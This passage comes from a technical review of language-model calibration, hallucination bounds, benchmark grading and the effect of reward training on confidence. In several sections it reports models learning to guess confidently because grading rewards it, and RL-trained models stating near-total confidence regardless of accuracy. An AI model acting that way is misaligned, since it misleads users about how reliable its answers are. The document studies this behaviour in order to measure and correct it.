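The probability of the favoured answer falls from 70% to 60%, and the combined probability of the alternatives rises from 30% to 40%. When the favoured answer is right, as Canberra is here, the loss rises by log(70/60) = 0.154. When one of the alternatives is right, the loss falls by log(40/30) = 0.288. The favoured answer is right on 60% of the questions in the group, so the average change in loss is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023. The model can make this small improvement without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

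### Calibration as the absence of easy gains

Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an outcome. In their example, the true probability is 0% when the input is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve can't match those steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

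Calibration depends on whether a simple correction to the finished predictions would lower the loss. A predictor is locally loss-optimal for a given kind of correction if no correction of that kind would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities, such as changing every 70% to 60%, lowers its expected loss. A perfectly calibrated predictor can still be far from the best possible one.

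They also proved an approximate version. For squared error, if a predictor's smoothed calibration error is e, the best gentle remapping of its predictions lowers the loss by at least e² and at most 2e. For Model A, the imaginary model whose confidence was 30 points too high, e is 0.30. Subtracting those 30 points lowers its Brier score by 0.09, which equals e².

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this to language models, which can express the same answer in many ways. They group the possible replies to a question by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. The highest total is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most probable answer is right. For example, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

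The corrections that matter here act on groups of replies. A correction sets a factor for each level of confidence, multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest group by that factor, and rescales all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such correction lowers its log loss:

E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p_τ(y | x)] for every τ

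Here x is a question, y is the reference reply, E is the average over questions, and p is the model's probability for the reply. The rule τ sets the factors, and p_τ is the probability after the correction.

The proof uses a very small correction that raises or lowers the probability of the favoured answer only where the model is 70% confident. The loss changes in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy at that level, so if there is a gap, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If there is no gap, the slope is zero, and because the log loss is convex in these corrections, none of them can lower it.

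### What is proved and what is conjectured

The equivalence is a theorem that holds for any model and any way of grouping replies, but it doesn't establish whether actual base models satisfy either side of it. To show that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more claims, which they present as conjectures with partial support.

Błasiok and colleagues argued informally that next-token training leaves no gain that the model could easily have learned. A few extra layers could compute a simple correction to the model's predictions, so if one would noticeably lower the loss, either further training would have found it or the developers would have added the layers. A related theorem shows that if small networks can compute the corrections, the best network in a family of slightly larger ones has almost nothing to gain from them. Real training adjusts weights step by step and may not find the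 best network, so it has no such guarantee.

The argument also requires the loss to be low on new text, not just on the training text. Błasiok and colleagues use this requirement to explain why many older image classifiers were overconfident. Developers trained them on small datasets until they fitted the training images almost perfectly, which can increase the loss on new images. Language models are trained on far more data, often seeing each text only once, and developers stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise.

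The other conjecture is about when a correction is easy to learn. A model can change the probability of a whole reply only one token at a time, starting with the first. In the Canberra example, the correction multiplies the chance of starting with "Canberra" by 6/7 and the chance of starting with "Sydney" by 4/3. It leaves the chance of starting with "The" at 30%, because 70% of the replies that start that way go on to name Canberra, the same share as overall. In replies that start with "The", the correction comes later, when the model generates the city's name. Computing these factors requires the probability, at each token, that the reply will end in the model's favoured answer.

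Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small, shallow circuit can compute the corrected next-token probabilities from the original ones and these running estimates. A network could therefore represent the correction with little extra computation, though the theorem doesn't show that a network would learn it in training.

By this argument, a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates the first token. This doesn't require the model to identify the correct answer, so a researcher can check the condition using questions alone and predict whether the model is calibrated without an answer key.

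The condition predicts good calibration in some cases but not others. A model can probably tell at once that it will name Canberra about 70% of the time. On a long calculation, it usually can't tell what number its reasoning will reach, so calibration should break down when it reasons. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, which doesn't minimise log loss on text, and it doesn't cover questions unlike the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions.

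### Testing the prediction

The experiments covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets with open-ended answers: arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions that were hard for OpenAI's earlier models (SimpleQA). Each prompt began with five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a single word or number, a full sentence, or, for maths only, reasoning followed by a result.

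The researchers used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and sampled 50 replies to each, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it. They extracted the final answers and grouped those that meant the same, using another language model to compare them where text matching was not enough. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and graded that group's answer as right or wrong. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE and ran more than 650 evaluations.

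| | Trivia and facts | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct answer | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base model, reasoning | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Post-trained model, direct answer | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained model, reasoning | Not tested | Underconfident on word problems, overconfident on harder maths |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Calibration depended little on size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that larger base models were better calibrated. A small model can get most trivia questions wrong and still be calibrated if its 50 answers to each question differ often enough.

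Comparing three related models helps isolate the effect of the training objective. Mistral-7B is a base model. Other developers trained a version of it on example replies, then trained that version further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour replies that people or other models preferred. Unlike DPO, training on example replies uses the same log loss as next-token training. The base model and the version trained only on examples were both fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was much worse. This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from only one family of models.

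Nakkiran and colleagues have since broadened their description of this result. Their November 2025 abstract says that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, while the abstract of the conference version says that "instruction-tuning procedures" do. The new wording covers DPO, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but some instruction tuning does little harm, as the version of Mistral trained on examples shows.

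### Can a model predict its own answers?

In the most direct test of the condition, Nakkiran and colleagues added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter on GSM8K questions paired with the model's own 50 sampled answers, right or wrong. The adapter had to produce those answers immediately, in the same proportions as in the samples. For the reasoning style, it had to skip the reasoning and give the number the reasoning would have led to.

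They then measured, on 2,000 held-out questions, how far the adapter's loss remained above the lowest possible value. A large gap means that the model predicts its own answers poorly from the question alone. Five models and three styles gave 15 results. The original model was well calibrated wherever the gap was small. Both the gap and the calibration error were large when the models used reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

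Fifteen results from one model family on one dataset are limited evidence. Most of the badly calibrated cases also involve reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning might be responsible. The smallest model's result is better evidence for the theory because that model was poorly calibrated without doing any reasoning. Its answers were also hard to predict, which is when the theory predicts poor calibration.

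The experiment also shows that, with a little extra training, a model can predict how its direct answers will be distributed before it writes any of them. This is useful for deciding when to think, but the prediction covers only direct answers, so whether it is enough to make that decision is a separate question.

### A warning that takes many samples to read

Base models are calibrated on maths when they answer directly, even though many of those answers are wrong. Suppose a base model is asked for the result of a five-step sum 50 times. If it can't do the sum in one pass, its answers will vary, and the most common one might appear only ten times. Calibration means that answers with this level of agreement are right only about 20% of the time. The spread of a base model's direct answers therefore shows when they are unreliable, but any single answer looks as definite as a correct one would.

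Detecting the warning in a model's answer probabilities takes many samples, except on a multiple-choice test, where one pass gives the probability of every option. For an open-ended question such as a sum, fifty direct answers of five tokens each come to 250 tokens, which may be as long as a written solution. It would often be simpler to have the model think before answering.

Calibration limits how often a model can be consistently wrong. On questions where nearly all of a calibrated model's samples agree, nearly all of the shared answers must be right. But this holds only on average across those questions, so the model can still be confidently wrong on particular kinds of question, such as those about rare facts.

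When base models reason about maths, their semantic confidence is too low. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a word problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, even though that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern throughout GSM8K, where the most common answer after reasoning is almost always right but often comes from only a modest share of the attempts.

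This underconfidence applies to the most common answer among 50 attempts, but a user normally sees only one attempt. In the example, a single attempt has a 60% chance of being right, which equals the stated confidence. If the most common answer were right on every question, semantic confidence would always equal the success rate of one attempt. The loss of calibration is real, but agreement among reasoned attempts can still be a good guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

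Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a similar contrast between sampling and stated confidence in DeepSeek R1-32B, a post-trained reasoning model. When the model answered first and then stated its confidence, it was regularly overconfident, while semantic entropy, calculated from many sampled answers, remained a reliable signal. When the researchers forced the model to write a long chain of thought before answering, its stated confidence became much more useful, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning. They suggest that a long chain of thought lets the model explore the answers it might give, much as repeated sampling does. If so, the model needs extra computation to estimate its reliability well, even before it can decide whether a question needs more.

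Models also struggle to describe the spread of their answers in words. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 post-trained models to summarise every answer they might give to a question and how likely each one was. A second model then read each summary and filled in missing words in the first model's actual answers. The summary's score is the difference between these predictions and those the second model made when it saw 50 of the answers instead, so a lower score means a closer match.

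| Model | Its ordinary answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |

For all three models, a summary written after reasoning predicted the model's answers less well than a single ordinary answer did. In 36% of cases, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries listed several possibilities when its samples all agreed. When the researchers put a model's own samples in the prompt, its summaries were about as good as the ones people wrote from the same kind of information. The models could evidently write such a summary, but they could not get the necessary information without sampling.

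Kirchhof and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, and it didn't help. This is compatible with the success of the LoRA adapters because the two tasks are different. An adapter produces one answer at a time, and its answers have to come out in the right proportions over many runs. A summary has to state all the possible answers and their probabilities in one piece of text, and a model can produce answers in the right proportions without being able to do that.

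### What the training text leaves out

Next-token training encourages a model that is unsure of an answer to spread its probability over several guesses. The model could instead stop and work the answer out, but ordinary text contains relatively few examples of this. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed version of the thought process behind it. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which presents the finished argument and leaves out the mathematician's other attempts and checks.

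Suppose a text gives a hard question followed immediately by the answer. The writer may have spent an hour working it out, but the text doesn't include that work. The log loss then rewards a model for putting probability on plausible answers and penalises it for putting probability on "let me work this out", because those words don't come next. If most text is like this, next-token training teaches a model to guess when it should think, without making its probabilities any less calibrated.

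That conclusion has been argued for but not demonstrated. The two papers instead use the idea of missing thoughts to motivate adding machine-written reasoning to training text so that models learn more from it. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, for example, created 150,000 such examples from scientific and technical writing and another 150,000 from legal writing.

Some text includes reasoning, and base models learn to imitate it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoned when the five examples in the prompt contained reasoning, and generally answered at once when the examples were short. The prompt set the style for both easy and hard questions. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out reasoning even when the examples gave only a number, but the researchers excluded those replies. The experiments therefore don't show whether the models reasoned specifically on the questions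 that needed it.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), in which most models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same kind of errors in text from someone else. The proposed cause is that their post-training data contained few words that signal a correction, whereas 99% of examples in datasets written by reasoning models contained at least one. This fits the argument about missing deliberation, but the evidence is correlational and concerns post-training data. Noticing an error already on the page is also easier than anticipating one.

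### Where a stated confidence comes from

When a person writes "I'm 90% sure", the number describes that person's knowledge. A model trained on the sentence learns to predict what such a writer would say. Training with log loss can make the model well calibrated about whether "90%" comes next in the text, but it does not tie the number to the model's own chance of being right. This would explain why the base models studied by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues were so much worse calibrated in the percentages they stated than in their token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly cites evidence that stated confidence mimics the language of the training data and does not reflect real uncertainty.

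Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace the confidence that models state back to training documents. They used 11 open models, including several from the OLMo family, whose developers publish the training data. For each test question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply. They then estimated how much each document had influenced the stated confidence. To do this, they compared how training on the document would change the model with how the model would have to change to make that stated confidence more likely.

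The main measure is the number of times documents about the topic had more influence than documents about confidence, divided by the number of times the reverse was true. A ratio below 1 means that the documents about confidence had more influence more often. For documents from the next-token training data, the ratio was 0.75 for OLMo2-13B, 1.12 for OLMo2-7B and 1.11 for the older OLMo-7B. The largest model therefore appears to rely more on generic expressions of confidence, and the two smaller ones slightly more on documents about the topic.

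This only weakly supports the idea that models simply imitate confident writing. Xia and colleagues warn that estimates of a single document's influence are noisy, and the method finds only documents that share words with the question or the request. A high ratio also wouldn't prove that a model's confidence was justified, since a document about the right topic may contain no information about how reliable the model is on that topic. The idea remains plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

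### A record the model never sees

A person who has taken many arithmetic tests has some idea of how often they get long sums wrong, but a base model has no comparable record. People wrote most of its training text without reference to the model, so the text doesn't show how often this model gets five-step sums right. Training uses feedback on each token to adjust the model's weights, which is how its probabilities become calibrated, but it never shows the model a list of its successes and failures. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues more generally that nothing in training selects for an accurate model of oneself. Like the reasoning above, this is an argument rather than an experimental result, although experiments with post-trained models give it some support.

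The clearest support comes from *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026). Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The models replied yes or no and also attempted the questions. On factual questions, they largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. This is what we would expect if they had learned from text which questions are difficult in general.

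Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. A model that knows its own abilities should do better than another model on questions that it says it can answer and the other says it can't. The models barely did, and the small advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the models' overall accuracy. A model's judgement of whether it could answer a question predicted another model's success about as well as its own. Maths looked like an exception only because the reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure, and probabilities might have revealed some self-knowledge that this test missed.

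A general sense of difficulty still helps a model decide when to think, because questions that are hard for most models are often hard for any particular one. It helps least where models differ, for example on a sum that one model can do in a single pass and another can't. Records of past performance can fill part of this gap. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained models on past questions and answers marked right or wrong to predict whether new answers would be right. The predictions were accurate and, after a final adjustment, well calibrated. The resulting predictor also worked on answers from model families it had not been trained on, so most of what it learned was about questions and answers in general, and little of it was something only the answering model could have known.

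## How confident errors arise from rare facts, grading and later training

Calibration limits how often a model is wrong when it is confident, but not how often it is wrong overall. A model that answers every question falsely and gives each answer 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A base model can come close to this when it completes a sentence about an obscure person's birthday. It may give every date a probability of about 0.3%, which fairly reflects the information it has, but the program generating the text still picks one. The resulting sentence, such as "She was born on 14 March", doesn't show how low that probability was.

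In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a lower bound on how often base models make such errors. They also argued that the errors survive later training because the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

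### Why generating is at least as hard as checking

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a text as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this task if someone sets a cutoff and accepts the texts to which the model gives a higher probability. A base model that rarely generated errors would also be a good classifier. If nothing distinguishes valid texts from errors, as with a stranger's possible birthdays, the model must therefore generate errors. The bound is

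err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model contains an error.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets.
- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
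- δ is a measure of mismatch with the training text. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The training text contains no errors by assumption, so the bound applies even with ideal data.

The classifier can accept an error or reject valid text, and the proof treats these two mistakes separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If a share r of the training distribution falls below the cutoff, the classifier wrongly rejects it, and these mistakes make up r/2 of the test. The model must then put at least r − δ of its own probability below the cutoff. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each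 has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

Next-token training should keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were not zero, the model could lower its log loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together, and training should already have made this easy improvement.

In an example about birthdays, each question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which are the counts the bound uses. The model has memorised the dates for 80% of the questions and gives every date a probability of 1/365 on the other 20%. The cutoff is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for an unknown person, including the true one. Those true dates make up half of 20%, or 10%, of the test, and the classifier gets everything else right, so err_iiv is 0.10. The model and the training text both put 80% of their probability on replies the classifier accepts,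 so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 = 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365 = 19.9%.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows what share of future questions will concern facts missing from the training data, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such a share by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large archive are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions will probably concern people whose birthdays are not in the archive. Kalai and colleagues call the fraction of mentions that appear only once the singleton rate, sr. It matters because it estimates how often birthdays missing from the training data will come up, even though a model may well memorise those that appear there once.

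For facts with no pattern, they proved that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because "I don't know" also counts as a valid reply. The proof relies on the missing answers being random. The training data contain no information about them, so they might as well be chosen after training ends, and no training method could make the classifier better than chance on them.

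Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples and δ = 0, the formula gives a slightly lower minimum of 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%. With a million, the third term grows to 11.8% and the minimum falls to 7.7%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound is nearly the best possible by describing a model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise. With a billion examples, that model's error rate is at most 20.0%.

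Models rarely get country capitals wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound allows an error rate near zero.

Other errors occur because the model can't represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence is more than two words back. If both are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Errors on a five-step sum that the model can't complete in a single pass seem to be of this kind. Thinking before answering can correct them, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data.

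### Does the bound apply to real models?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the singleton rate because the models' mismatch with the training text also grew, as the bound allows.

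They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and deliberately increased the mismatch. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training T5-Small, the smallest model, its false statements fell by roughly 40%, although 27.65% of the facts still appeared only once. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The experiments support the general relationship, but the models are very small by current standards.

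The size of the effect in large models is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give no singleton rate for any real model's training data, so their bound can't be compared with an observed error rate. They also assume that each fact can be written in only one way and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. They expect more errors when these assumptions fail.

Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good-quality training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. They were responding to a different argument, from computability theory, that some errors are unavoidable. Their result is compatible with the singleton bound because more data can lower the singleton rate. But some facts are never written down, and OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate*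 argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

According to the same summary, hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. In the birthday example, a model that said "I don't know" for every unknown person would make no errors. The bound allows this because δ would rise to 0.20, as the model would no longer imitate the training text, which gives dates for those people. Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't be enough, because a model that matched the text would decline each question as often as writers do, regardless of whether it knew the answer.

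Kalai and colleagues conclude that a good assistant should be poorly calibrated against the training text. A model that declines to answer can still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, since its confidence in the answers it gives can match their accuracy. Next-token training doesn't make a model decline, so that behavior has to come from later training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

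Developers mostly choose models and training methods by benchmark accuracy. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

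They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 points for each wrong answer to the same results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 | −210 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 | −46 |

When the models could decline to answer, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When instructed never to decline, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% of questions and o4-mini on 20.2%. GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points of accuracy by answering another 61.7% of the questions. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of these extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given by choice.

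The proposed remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and score by it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, one at 75% breaks even, and one at 90% gains 0.6. Setting t = 0 gives ordinary accuracy, t = 0.5 a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, and t = 0.9 a penalty of 9.

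Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, and declined if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated threshold of 0.5, it raised all four scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini.

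### Is a stated penalty enough?

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty made them decline more often in nearly every case, but not often enough.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points. How often the models declined depended on the wording of the options and hardly at all on the penalty for an error.

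In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so they no longer had to estimate their own reliability. They still failed to apply the rule, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Gemma 3 27B does better but still gives its own confidence too little weight. Kumaran and colleagues found that a 1-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

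These results show that an instruction is not enough for existing models. They don't refute the proposal to change benchmarks, because that proposal is meant to influence how developers train and select future models. Training on the rule isn't straightforward either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline at particular thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training.

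Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would not always gain much by declining. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, studied learning from examples when every question has two possible answers. Up to t = 0.5, declining does not help, because the better guess is right at least half the time. Above that, declining can reduce the shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), which is 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9. The gain is close to this limit for some kinds of pattern, but for others it hardly grows with the penalty.

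Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real conversations and that their scheme does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess". The second limitation matters because post-training also affects how models hedge.

### Raters and reward models that prefer assurance

To train an assistant on people's preferences, many developers first train a reward model to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, the assistant will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

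*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human raters also marked down expressions of doubt, and they had no particular liking for expressions of certainty. This preference for plain statements may help explain why a wrong answer so often comes with no comment on its reliability.

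Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same bias with numerical confidence scores. They added a score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of a reply and a score of 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the reply.

To test whether this bias makes assistants overconfident, they trained versions of Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each started from a model trained only on example replies. The table shows results for direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals average stated confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

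| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 93% |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 100% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 82% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward model. In both, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. With the ordinary reward model, the assistant learned to state almost complete confidence in everything, and its AUROC fell nearly to chance. The corrected reward model had extra training to prefer high confidence on replies that people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected.

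Ordinary PPO, in the second row, is less clearly harmful. It lowered ECE in nine of 12 comparisons in Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, although they describe it as worsening calibration. On CommonsenseQA, the model's confidence hardly changed while its accuracy rose. The harm is clear only when the model is prompted to state its confidence during training and the biased reward model scores those statements.

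The method in the last row leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the reply, and then adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward, a is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90% confidence, a reply gains 0.8 points if its reward is 1 point above average and loses 0.8 if it is 1 point below. Neither repair requires answers marked right or wrong, so the assistant learns to match its confidence to the reward model's score for the reply, which may be wrong. The repairs also did little for discrimination, since AUROC on this test was no higher than before PPO. The better-calibrated confidence would therefore be no better at identifying questions that need thought.

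Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same kind of preferences. In the four open model families that Moon studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 points higher after preference optimisation than after training on example replies. This matches the earlier comparison of Mistral models. The training stages also used different data, so the preference objective may not have caused the whole increase.

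### Rewards that count only correctness

For maths and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's preference for confident wording, but it can still make models overconfident.

Suppose the evidence available to a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. The model minimizes its expected log loss by assigning the answers those same probabilities. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points under the correctness reward. If it always gives the likelier answer, it earns an average of 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, though that answer is still right only 60% of the time. The spread among sampled answers,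 which could be used to predict errors in the base model, disappears.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how Qwen3-8B changed during training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On competition maths problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but the part of ECE due to overconfidence still rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

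They explain this with a proof that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct reply. That is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct replies earns just as much reward. But when the model can't tell which answer is right, it does earn more by concentrating on the most likely one, as in the example above.

Rewarding only correctness also doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, since the reward is the same whether the stated confidence is 10% or 100%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several rewards and found the most overconfidence with the one that scored only correctness. Some rewards that also scored the stated confidence gave good calibration at similar accuracy.

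*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with training on correct answers. The GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average but remained extremely overconfident, while training on correct answers reduced ECE to about 7% on one dataset and 4% on another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which raises token probabilities whatever the training method.

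The training algorithm can also add bias. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. They rewarded it with the log of the probability it had given to the actual outcome, which should produce calibrated predictions. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and training with it gave an ECE of 0.29. When they removed that division, ECE fell to 0.04. PPO and another algorithm without that step did about as well.

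Suppose the true probability of an effect is 70%, and the model's two sampled predictions are 80% and 90%. When the effect occurs, the 90% prediction scores 0.059 above the average of the two, and when it doesn't, 0.347 below. On average it does worse, by 0.7 × 0.059 − 0.3 × 0.347 = −0.063, so training should favour 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both distances into 1, which removes the information that the 90% prediction falls much further below the average when the effect doesn't occur than it rises above it when the effect does. The average for the 90% prediction becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours the more overconfident prediction.

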